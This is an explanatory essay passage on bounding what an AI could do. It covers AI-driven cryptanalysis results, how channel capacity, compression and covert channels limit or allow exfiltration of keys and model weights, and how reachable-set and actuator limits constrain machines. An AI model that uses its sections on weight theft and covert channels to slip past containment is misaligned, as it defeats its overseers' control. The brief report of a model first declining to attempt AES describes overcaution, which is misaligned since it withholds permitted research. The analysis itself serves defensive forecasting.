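RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, lets anyone encrypt a message using a published number, but only someone who knows that number's two prime factors can decrypt it. That August, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, along with Rivest's estimate that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years with the best known method and the fastest computers. In April 1994 a team factored the 129-digit number after about eight months' work, using around 1,600 computers lent over the internet by some 600 volunteers.

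Better methods and faster computers explain only part of that gap. A table in the inventors' 1978 paper gives factoring times for an algorithm by Richard Schroeppel on a computer doing a million steps a second. A 100-digit number would take 74 years and a 200-digit one 3.8 billion years. Schroeppel's formula for a number *n* is exp(√(ln *n* · ln ln *n*)) steps, which comes to about 11,000 years for 125 digits. The famous estimate was therefore more than a trillion times higher than the time needed by a method that its author cited within a year.

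The table itself held up well. The 1994 team used the equivalent of about 5,000 years of work on a machine doing a million instructions a second. That is close to the formula's estimate, although an instruction is not quite the same as one of Schroeppel's steps. The team also illustrates how the computing power available to an attacker can grow, since none of its members owned nearly that much.

### Quantum estimates for RSA

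In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor large numbers efficiently. No existing machine is big enough to threaten RSA encryption, so researchers estimate how many qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, an attack would need. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a machine has to combine many physical qubits to get one reliable "logical" qubit.

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) revised his and Martin Ekerå's 2019 estimate of what an attack on 2,048-bit RSA, a common key size, would need. The change comes entirely from better methods, because he kept the same assumptions about hardware: a grid in which each qubit interacts with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and a correction cycle of one microsecond.

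| Estimate | Qubits | Time | Qubits × days | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million | Grid with 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Under 7 million | The same |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 million | Cat qubits with almost no bit flips |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | About 45,000 | At least 3.14 days | At least 0.14 million | Cat qubits with a bit flip about once an hour |

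The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA fell by a factor of 20 between 2019 and 2025, but the product of qubits and time may hardly have changed, because Gidney's 2025 design uses fewer qubits and runs for longer. The limited size of quantum computers still protects RSA less than it did under the earlier estimate, since an attacker can wait a week for the result.

Gidney writes that people widely assumed factoring an *n*-bit number would need at least *n* logical qubits, because arithmetic on such numbers seemed to require a register that long. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to factor with little more than half as many. Their method needed about two trillion of the most resource-intensive operations, compared with three billion in the 2019 design. Gidney then cut the two trillion more than a hundredfold.

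Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the quantum computing company Alice & Bob, give the 2026 figures in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. A cat qubit suppresses bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, so the machine needs far fewer qubits for error correction. The headline estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips. Even the two months required for a smaller test problem is far beyond anything experimenters have measured. This design needs about a fortieth as many qubits as Gidney's, but each has to be much better, so part of the drop from a million to 23,000 comes from assuming better qubits rather than from better methods.

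### What AI found in 2026

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two well-studied cryptographic designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost of finding each attack at roughly $100,000. It also describes a preliminary result on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices.

| Target | Earlier cost | New cost | Has anyone run it? |
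|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small challenge version | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps | Yes, in a few hours on one server |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ gates | At most 2¹⁰⁸ gates | No |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ gates | At most 2¹⁸² gates | No |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2⁹⁹ encryptions | 2⁸⁹·³ to 2⁹¹·⁴ encryptions | No |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ steps | Under an hour on a desktop computer | Yes |

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review in a competition run by the US standards institute NIST before an attack on it was found. The attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and check, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this branch of cryptography. Straznickas and Weis explain in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the attack uses a hidden symmetry to halve the size of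 the hardest problem an attacker must solve. Van Gent and Pulles had warned in *HAWK* (2025) that anyone who knew such a symmetry could halve the scheme's bits of security, but nobody had found one that an attacker could obtain.

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that the attack combines well-known tools more thoroughly than people had, and he was struck by how little new mathematics it took. HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its keys, but that would have made it less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. They withdrew it the next day, according to Saarinen (2026) in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*.

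Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, describes HAWK-512 as falling from a 128-bit target to at most 108 bits, but the two figures use different units. The target is the work of trying every 128-bit AES key, which NIST puts at about 2¹⁴³ gates, while the 108 bits means 2¹⁰⁸ gates. Measured in gates, the scheme has dropped from slightly above its target to 35 bits below it. Straznickas and Weis also give an unproven estimate of about 2⁸¹ gates. The 100-megawatt data centre from the energy calculations could do about 2⁹⁴ 8-bit operations in a year, which is between the two estimates. The comparison is rough because an 8-bit operation takes many gates and neither estimate includes the work of fetching data from memory. Whether a large data centre could break HAWK-512 now depends on these details, which hardly mattered when the estimate was 2¹⁵⁰ gates.

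The AES result is more modest. It makes the 2013 attack 200 to 800 times faster but still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so the limit on data still rules it out. Mythos found no attack that works against all ten rounds. At first it would not try, on the grounds that AES was too well studied, and an Anthropic researcher had to prompt it repeatedly to look for something hard.

Some reported reductions in the computing power an attack needs turn out to be wrong. In June 2026 four researchers published a method that they conjectured would break HAWK in polynomial time, meaning the work would grow only as a fixed power of the key's size. Their reasoning depended on four untested assumptions. Saarinen spent two days implementing the method with the help of language models. The attack's central step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at size 8 and in none of 51 trials at size 16. With such a low success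 rate at size 8, 51 trials are too few to prove much, but a quantity that he linked to the number of attempts needed rose from 242 at size 8 to 87,330 at size 16. He concluded that the attack did not run in polynomial time. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, acknowledged the mistake and said that AI had outpaced his team both in attacking HAWK and in checking the attack.

Saarinen also used AI to develop an attack on a set of public challenges based on McEliece, an older public-key system. Each challenge is labelled with the amount of computation a crude exhaustive search would need. His program solved the one labelled 2²⁵² in just over six minutes on a 12-core laptop, which is about 2⁴⁴ steps. When the contest closed in 2024, nobody had solved any with a label above 2⁸³. The attack exploits unusual settings in those challenges and does not work against the standardised version of McEliece,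 but it shows that the computation needed by the crudest method can be a poor guide to how much the best one needs.

Published figures may also lag behind what a capable opponent knows. IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, now one of the main ways of attacking ciphers, while working on an earlier encryption standard in the 1970s. They kept it secret until outsiders published it around 1990. Checking an attack adds to the delay. Mythos took a week to find its AES attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Someone who only wants to read messages can skip that step and just try the attack.

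### A broader test

*CryptanalysisBench* gives a better idea of what AI can do across many designs. It contains 191 tasks, most based on ciphers and signature schemes that lost in NIST competitions. People had already published practical attacks on 49 of these schemes. The models broke between 65% and 86% of these 49 within two hours each, and Claude Mythos 5 did best. Sonnet 4.5, an older Claude model, broke nine.

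None of the other 142 schemes had a published attack fast enough to run within the test's limits, and nearly all had no published practical attack at all. The models broke 14 of them at full strength. Fluri and colleagues classify ten of these as bugs in the designers' submitted code and two as gaps in the written specification. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself. Two models independently found the flaw in SpoC, an encryption scheme, and recovered its full 128-bit key with two requests. KINDI's designers had published a proof that their scheme resisted this type of attack, and Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong. Aumasson also asked language models to check security proofs from a major 2026 conference, and they found problems in most of the proofs, although a faulty proof does not make the scheme insecure.

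Some of the 49 known attacks may have been in the models' training data. To test for this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The best attack on it appeared only in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the setting they tested, that attack works with 11 public values. Some models worked out a new, simpler attack that worked with 25, but none matched the best attack or succeeded with 15 or fewer.

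With 16 hours per task, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42 with two hours. Among the other 142 schemes, which the benchmark also includes in weakened versions, 57 tasks changed from failure to success. In about 49 of those, the shorter run had already found the weakness, and the model needed the extra time to write the attack code and let it finish. Most of the additional full-strength breaks came from faulty implementations, so the extra hours did little to expose weaknesses in the designs themselves.

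### The refuted hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which many computer scientists had used in place of a proven lower bound on the computation a problem needs. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, is satisfied. It held that every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since written a simpler refutation, using ChatGPT extensively.

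Even a much faster method for solving 3-SAT problems might not speed up the search for a cipher's key. The search can be restated as a 3-SAT problem, but this takes roughly one variable for each gate in the circuit that tests a key, and Perlner and Liu put that circuit at about three million gates. If a new method solved a problem with *n* variables in 2^√*n* steps instead of 2^*n*, it would still need about 2¹⁷³² steps for three million variables, while trying every 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸. Even if a better circuit needed only 30,000 gates, the new method would take about 2¹⁷³ steps.

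The hypothesis was about how work grows as problems become arbitrarily large, but a cipher has a fixed size, so a method that is better in the limit can be useless at the size that matters. The attack on HAWK is the reverse case. The work it requires still grows exponentially, but it halved the exponent at the sizes people planned to use, which was enough to make the scheme no longer viable. The refutation removed support for many theoretical results without showing how to break any particular cipher, but it is a reason not to treat a widely trusted conjecture as a proof.

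### Will symmetric ciphers hold?

Symmetric ciphers such as AES use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Aumasson, who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, is confident that language models will not break the established ones. He argues that designers combine the components in ways whose security is well understood, and that the components have no mathematical structure to exploit. BLAKE3, for example, is a long sequence of additions, rotations and bitwise comparisons that nobody can describe more simply. Nearly all attacks on such designs rely on statistical traces that a change in the input leaves in the output. Researchers have already spent thousands of hours searching for these traces, and finding them takes experiments as well as reasoning.

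Green makes a similar argument. He compares designing a symmetric cipher to driving a tractor into quicksand and covering it with cement, and doubts that more hours of machine intelligence will break such a cipher. He is less sure of public-key schemes, which need a mathematical problem with a secret shortcut. People have found only a handful of these problems, and too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

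HAWK's collapse fits this view, but some of the other results fit it less easily. AES does have some mathematical structure, because each round uses a substitution table based on a neat algebraic formula. The new attack on seven rounds exploits that formula. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, a separate team, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026), also used the formula to improve on the 2013 attack. They were surprised that nobody had examined this use of it before, even though AES is the most studied cipher and had been scrutinized for decades.

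LEA is harder to reconcile with Aumasson's confidence. It uses the same three kinds of operation as BLAKE3, yet the work needed to attack 13 of its rounds fell from 2⁸⁶ steps to under an hour on a desktop. Anthropic is still working out how the attack varies from key to key. SpoC's flaw was in how its designers combined the components, which is the part Aumasson considers safest. Both ciphers have received far less attention than AES, so his confidence seems better founded for a few famous designs than for symmetric ciphers in general.

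The strongest protection may be the rounds that known attacks don't reach. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks take about 2¹⁶ steps on five rounds of AES, 2⁴⁰ on six and 2¹⁰⁰ on seven. Because the number of steps rises so steeply, cutting eight or nine bits from the seven-round attack does little to endanger the full ten rounds. ChaCha, another widely used cipher, has 20 rounds, and the benchmark's best listed attack on seven of them takes 2¹⁴⁸ steps. Other ciphers have a smaller margin. PRESENT-80, an international standard for small devices, has 31 rounds, and an attack on 29 of them is already slightly faster than trying every 80-bit key.

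A defender can allow for better methods by choosing a longer key. HAWK-512 lost 42 bits of security in a single step. Nothing suggests that full AES is about to lose that many, but if AES-128 did, an attacker would need about 2⁸⁶ trial encryptions, which a very large data centre might manage within a few years. AES-256 would still require about 2²¹⁴, which leaves room for an attacker much better at mathematics than anyone who has studied the cipher so far.

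## Bandwidth: what a narrow channel rules out and what it lets through

An AI needs communication links as well as energy and computing power. A system in a data centre uses these links to send out data, learn about the world and direct people or machines elsewhere. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot quickly send a large file over a link that carries few bits per second. Whether this limit prevents a harmful act depends on how many bits the act requires.

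### Channel capacity

A channel is anything that carries signals from a sender to a receiver. Its capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry messages while keeping the error rate as low as its users want. Claude Shannon introduced the concept of capacity in 1948.

Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

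bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Suppose the sender transmits X and noise turns it into Y. The receiver, who sees only Y, still has some uncertainty about X, written H(X|Y). The transmission has therefore conveyed

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

bits, a quantity known as the mutual information. The capacity is the largest value this can take when the sender is free to choose how often to use each symbol.

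For a signal in steady random noise, Shannon found that

C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, W the range of frequencies in hertz, P the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. Strictly speaking, "bandwidth" means W, and Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, criticise security specialists for using the word to mean capacity. A line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits a second. Making the signal another thousand times stronger would only double that, and so would adding a second line.

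No encoding can exceed a channel's capacity, so a cleverer sender can only get closer to it. But the physical capacity of ordinary equipment is often very large. The coaxial cable from the dispute over the brain could in principle carry 160 billion bits a second, or a terabyte in 50 seconds. Most links are slower than physics allows because their owners chose or paid for a lower speed, so the limit can change if that choice changes.

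### How long a transfer takes

The minimum time to send a file over a channel is the file's size in bits divided by the channel's capacity. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a channel of one megabit per second, sending the model takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, while sending a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a millisecond.

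| What the sender transmits | Size in bits | Time at 1 megabit per second | Time at 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten yes/no answers | 10 | 10 microseconds | 10 seconds |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 0.26 milliseconds | 4 minutes |
| A page of plain text | 24,000 | 24 milliseconds | 7 hours |
| 10 gigabytes of data | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 22 hours | 2,500 years |
| 1 terabyte of model weights | 8 × 10¹² | 93 days | 250,000 years |

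Slowing the channel by a factor of a million delays the weights by 250,000 years but the key by only four minutes. To hold back the key for a year, a defender would have to cut the channel to one bit every 34 hours, which would make it useless for almost anything else. A capacity limit therefore supports a confident forecast when the harmful act needs a large transfer, but not when a few bits are enough.

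A forecast that a narrow link will keep a large file from getting out holds only for a limited time, because the amount an adversary can send is the link's capacity multiplied by the time it stays open. One megabit per second adds up to about four terabytes a year. A narrow link therefore gives the defender a delay, which is most useful if somebody is likely to notice the transfer and stop it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proposal to protect models' weights by limiting how much data AI servers can send out.

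### Compression

A file's size is often a poor estimate of how many bits the sender has to transmit. Suppose a weather station sends one of four reports, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. It could give each report a two-bit label, but the labels 0, 10, 110 and 111 use only 1.75 bits on average, because the most common report gets the shortest label. Shannon's source coding theorem shows that no scheme can use fewer bits on average if the receiver must recover every report exactly, since 1.75 bits is the entropy of the source.

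That is a firm floor, but a forecaster can't calculate it without the true probabilities. Nobody knows these for text or model weights, and a better predictor makes shorter messages possible. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the common program gzip shrinks most text to about a third of its size, while a language model can shrink Wikipedia articles to about a tenth. The sender and receiver both need a copy of the model, so the saving depends on what the receiver already has.

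The floor applies only if the receiver needs an exact copy. Rinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed them, which reduced them to about 3% of their original size. They also tried a version of the game Twenty Questions, in which a player can pick out one object from a million with 20 yes/no answers. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted a problem and then asked ten yes/no questions about its approach. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. Sending the ten answers took only ten bits, while a full solution from Opus would have taken roughly 2,700 to 18,000 bits.

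Haiku's revised solutions were right 23% to 72% of the time on five easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on three harder ones, counting only problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had at first got wrong. Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement did not come from the ten bits. Compared with Haiku's own answers, Opus's answers led to better results on five of the eight benchmarks, by 1 to 9 percentage points, the same result on one and worse results on two.

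Those results don't show the minimum, either. One of the harder benchmarks, AIME, consists of mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ten bits are enough to send any such number, so Opus could have passed on every correct answer it had, but the question-and-answer method recovered 7% of them.

Brown and colleagues report that compression can also make model weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss, which would cut the 93 days to between one and six. A forecast based on the full file size may therefore be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. The thief only needs to move the smallest copy that is still useful, and better compression can shrink that copy further.

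### The confinement problem

A limit on one channel does not restrict any other. If an adversary has a second link of 100 megabits per second that the defender left out of the calculation, the terabyte takes 22 hours instead of 93 days. Physically moving disk drives is also a channel, and companies with a lot of data sometimes send drives by lorry because that is faster than their internet connection.

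In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would solve this confinement problem, but Lampson considered that quite impractical. Otherwise the customer has to rely on a supervising program to block every channel through which data could leak, and Lampson thought there was unlikely to be a rigorous way of identifying them all in even a moderately complex system. Some are covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, and there may be others that nobody knew existed.

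Because blocking every covert channel could require a lot of resources, Lampson suggested that customers who can accept some leakage could instead put an upper bound on the channels' capacity. This is the same approach as limiting outgoing data, and it has the same weakness, which is that short messages can still get through.

Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, went further and argued that designers can never completely eliminate covert channels from many practical systems. Useful programs have to exchange information, such as confirmations that a message has arrived, and measures that reduce the leakage often slow down legitimate work. In one of their examples, 15 users must all approve each change to a database, and the system could make covert signals harder to read by rejecting approvals at random. If it rejects each user's approval 10% of the time, a change needs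 about five attempts on average, but at 35% it needs about 640.

### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang also showed that a channel with a capacity of zero can still leak a secret. In their example, a noiseless channel takes one tick of the clock to send its first bit, two ticks for the second, four for the third, and so on, doubling each time. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

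n / (2ⁿ − 1)

bits per tick. This falls towards zero as n grows, and capacity is the rate in the long run, so the capacity is zero. Yet the channel delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a microsecond, a 20-bit message takes about a second and a 40-bit message about 13 days. A 256-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. They also mention a channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and nothing but noise from then on. It too has zero capacity.

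Capacity is a good measure for very long files, because a slow or fast start hardly affects the total time. Under the "small message criterion", proposed for short messages, a system's designers state how much leakage they will tolerate in terms of the message's length, the time it takes to get through and how accurately it arrives. They might accept a ten-bit leak that takes a week, for instance, but not one that takes a second. They can tighten the criterion for more sensitive information.

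Moskowitz and Kang intended designers to use the criterion alongside capacity. It makes the forecast more precise, but someone still has to decide which short messages would be dangerous, because measuring the channel can't determine that.

### What a controller can do with one observed bit

Information coming in also matters, since an adversary that cannot observe a system will usually have trouble steering it. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on this in 2000. They compared a controller that observes a system before acting with one that acts blind. Let X be the state of the system before the action, X′ its state afterwards and C the controller's choice of action. Then

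H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C)

The left-hand side is the entropy the controller removes. B is the most entropy any blind action could remove, whatever the system's starting probabilities, and I(X;C) is how many bits of information the controller's choice carries about the state. Each observed bit therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond B.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either press a button that reverses its state or leave it alone. A blind controller removes no entropy, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off whether or not the controller presses the button. A controller that looks first can make sure the lamp ends up off, observing one bit and removing one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gains only 0.53 bits of information, and the lamp ends up on 10% of the time, which leaves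 0.47 bits of entropy. If there were also a master switch that turned the lamp off whatever its state, the controller could remove the whole bit without looking.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, proves the theorem by grouping the possible states according to the action the controller takes. Within each group the action is the same for every state, so the controller can do no better than a blind one, which removes at most B of entropy on average. Observation helps only by sorting the states into groups, which contributes at most H(X) − H(X|C), or I(X;C).

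The bound can be loose. *Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, gives an example with a random string of five bits. If the controller guesses the string correctly, the string changes to all zeros. Otherwise it stays the same. A controller that sees four of the bits and guesses the fifth reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The best blind action can remove one bit, so the theorem implies that the controller observed at least 1.17 bits, although it actually observed four.

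Learning one bit can make more than one bit of difference. Suppose a four-digit combination, which is about 13 bits, protects a button that erases a million random bits. A controller that reads the combination can remove a million bits of entropy, while a blind one that always tries 0000 will almost certainly fail. The theorem allows this because, as *Proof Explained* emphasises, B covers every set of starting probabilities. These include the case where the combination is certain to be 0000 and the blind controller succeeds, so B is already at least a million bits. The theorem therefore does not limit how much more an adversary can do after learning a password.

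Entropy also doesn't depend on what the states mean. Switching off a lamp and cutting off a city's electricity each remove one bit of entropy if on and off were equally likely beforehand. Touchette and Lloyd treat entropy as one possible measure of a controller's performance and note that other applications may need different ones. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions. A cost function can give more weight to the city than to the lamp, but the analyst has to choose the weights.

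One bit can start or stop any large operation that people or machines have prepared in advance. If a besieged garrison has agreed to attack when it sees a lantern, the relieving army needs to send only one bit, because the soldiers, weapons and plan are already inside the town. A page of text might persuade someone to start a large operation.

Continuous control of an unstable system is more demanding. Touchette and Lloyd applied their theorem to the logistic map, a simple equation whose values can vary chaotically between 0 and 1. At one of the settings they tested, small errors grow about 1.5-fold at each step, so a controller needs at least 0.59 bits of new information per step to stop them growing. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, a controller with a coarse but otherwise accurate sensor came close to this minimum. An adversary would need a steady supply of information to keep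 correcting an unstable process from a distance. A slow enough link would make that impossible, although a controller installed next to the process would not depend on the link.

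## Actuators: computing what a machine can reach

A controller can act on a process only through actuators, which are parts that turn signals into physical action, such as motors, valves and heaters. Every actuator has a maximum output. Engineers use these limits to calculate which states a machine can reach. A state is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes the machine at one moment. The machine's reachable set contains every state it can get into within a given time while its actuators stay within their limits.

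Consider a vehicle that starts from rest on a flat road and can accelerate at no more than 2 metres per second squared. After *t* seconds it has gone at most

d = ½at²

which is 25 metres after five seconds. The formula contains nothing about the driver, so a commuter, a thief and a superintelligent AI all get the same 25 metres. If the vehicle also has to be standing still when the time is up, and its brakes are no stronger than its engine, it must spend half the time braking and gets only 12.5 metres.

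Someone standing 30 metres away is therefore safe for five seconds, but not for six. To cover 30 metres in five seconds, the vehicle would need to accelerate at 2.4 metres per second squared. That is a margin of 1.2, the same as the besiegers had, and it is just as fragile. On a road that drops one metre in every ten, gravity adds nearly 1 metre per second squared, and the vehicle travels about 37 metres in five seconds. The forecast fails because it left out the slope, even though the engine's limit still holds.

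### Harder machines and a worst-case opponent

Most machines have no such simple formula, and often someone is trying to keep them out of danger while someone else pushes them towards it. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) treats this as a game between two players. It shows how to calculate the backward reachable set, which contains all the states from which the attacker can force the system into danger within the time allowed, whatever the defender does. A vehicle doing 10 metres per second with the brakes described above needs 25 metres to stop, so if a wall is 20 metres ahead, the vehicle is already in the backward reachable set.

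The method gives each state *x* a value V(x, t), which is how close the system will come to danger within time *t* if both players do their best. Negative values mean that it gets inside the dangerous region. At *t* = 0 nobody has moved, so V is just the present distance from danger. The computer then extends the time in small steps. At each step it works out the players' best moves from every point on a grid of states and updates V. As the steps shrink, this becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation,

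∂V/∂t = min{0, maxₐ min_b ∇V · f(x, a, b)}

where *f* is the rate at which the state changes, *a* the defender's input and *b* the attacker's. Because of the zero, V can fall but never rise, so a vehicle that passes through the dangerous region and comes out the other side still counts as having crashed.

Mitchell and colleagues proved that the exact solution of this equation gives the true backward reachable set. Their rules slightly favour the attacker, who may see the defender's current move before choosing, but not future moves. The attacker can also represent wind or an uncertain measurement, which means assuming the worst case for either.

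Applied to air traffic, the method counts two aircraft, each with a known speed and a limited rate of turn, as in conflict if one could force its way within five nautical miles of the other. In about 1,600 examples from the control centre for northern California and Nevada, it caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, without any information about what the pilots intended.

The air traffic problem needs three numbers: two for relative position and one for relative heading. A grid with 100 values for each has a million points. With five numbers, the grid has ten billion points. A drone that can move and rotate freely needs at least 12 numbers, or 10²⁴ points. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could handle up to three dimensions interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. Better computers don't help much, because a thousand times as much memory allows only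 one or two more dimensions.

Researchers now often replace the grid with a neural network. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen et al., 2026) recommends learned methods when the state has many dimensions, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin et al., 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. The direction of any error matters when forecasting what an adversary can do: a reachable set that is slightly too large causes false alarms, while one that is slightly too small misses states the attacker can reach. Even the 2005 grid method could err in either direction. *ConDR* (2026) trains its network to overestimate the dangerous set, which is the safer error, but this training doesn't by itself prove that the finished network's estimate contains the whole set.

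### Weakening the actuators on purpose

A defender who can calculate a reachable set can also shrink it. Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, asked how far to turn down a system's actuators so that an attacker who commands them still can't reach a dangerous state. Their model is linear:

x_{k+1} = F x_k + G u_k

Here x_k is the state at step *k* and u_k is the list of inputs. F describes how the system moves by itself, and G describes how the inputs affect it. The square of input *i* can't exceed a limit γᵢ. The attacker can choose any inputs within those limits, by sending false commands or by feeding the controller false sensor readings.

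The exact reachable set is too hard to compute, so Kafash and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with as many dimensions as the state. They define V_k = x_kᵀ P x_k, where the matrix P sets the ellipsoid's shape, and search for a P and a number *a* between 0 and 1 for which

V_{k+1} ≤ aV_k + (1 − a) Σ uᵢ²/γᵢ

always holds. With *m* inputs, the sum is never more than *m*. If V_k is at most *m*, then V_{k+1} is at most *am* + (1 − *a*)*m*, which is *m* again. The system starts with V at zero, so no sequence of inputs can ever take it outside the ellipsoid where V equals *m*. A standard optimisation program finds the smallest ellipsoid of this kind. To design safer limits, the program lowers the γᵢ only until the ellipsoid no longer overlaps the dangerous states.

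Because the ellipsoid contains the whole reachable set, it may include states the machine can't reach, but it never leaves out one it can. This could make the limits stricter than necessary, but in a small example with two inputs, 10,000 simulated runs nearly filled the ellipsoid, so the limits were not much stricter than they needed to be.

The main test was a simulated platoon of three vehicles travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, one metre apart. Each vehicle has a built-in cruise control that tracks neighbouring vehicles, plus a second controller that takes commands over a network. The attacker controls all the network commands. At first, the acceleration limits on these commands were between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second squared, and an attack launched after 25 seconds made two of the vehicles collide. The method cut the limits to between 0.17 and 0.22, and the same attack no longer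 caused a crash.

These limits slow driving adjustments. Limited to 0.17 metres per second squared, the network controller acting alone takes about six seconds to change a vehicle's speed by one metre per second, up from about one second. The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) lists the technique among the available defences and notes the same drawback. It is also not always obvious where to apply the limits. *Enhancing Vehicle Platooning Safety via Control Node Placement and Sizing* (2025) points out that when a defender can control only some of the actuators, choosing the best ones is a computationally hard problem.

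The guarantee also assumes that the built-in cruise control keeps working, since it pulls the vehicles back towards their proper spacing. If the attacker disabled that too, then according to the model's equations, two vehicles could close the one-metre gap in about three seconds, even under the new limits. Unstable systems are worse. A self-balancing scooter, for example, falls over unless its motor keeps correcting it, so an attacker can do damage with a tiny push or by doing nothing. Kafash and colleagues note that the reachable set of such a system is unbounded, however weak the actuators are.

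### Limits in hardware and limits in software

A defender can set a limit by fitting a smaller motor or by adding code that rejects large commands. The calculation of what the machine can reach is the same in both cases, but an attacker who has taken over the computer can delete the code.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer, showed how much this can matter even without an attacker. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares it with an earlier model, the Therac-20, which had mechanical interlocks to stop it from operating in an unsafe arrangement, and independent circuits to monitor the electron beam. The manufacturer didn't duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

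The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same software error that was behind the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but nobody was injured because the interlocks limited the consequences. The interlocks' designers only had to know which physical arrangements were dangerous, so they didn't have to know about the error or imagine how an operator might trigger it.

The software's readings of the machine were also unreliable. During the overdoses, the radiation was intense enough to saturate the detectors, which then indicated a low dose. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without giving a reason. Ord and colleagues' warning about tiny calculated risks applies to that figure.

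The US Food and Drug Administration eventually concluded that correcting the known bugs wasn't enough. It asked for a hardware interlock that kept the beam off unless the turntable was in the right position. The manufacturer also added a circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and cut off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner thought there would "always be another bug", so fixing errors one at a time would never make such a machine safe.

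An interlock protects against a hostile program only if the program can't operate the interlock. Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and weapons were still often replacing hardware safety devices with software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups they kept. To forecast what an AI could do with a machine, someone has to trace what enforces the limits in the manual and whether the AI can change that part.

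### Robots that take orders from language models

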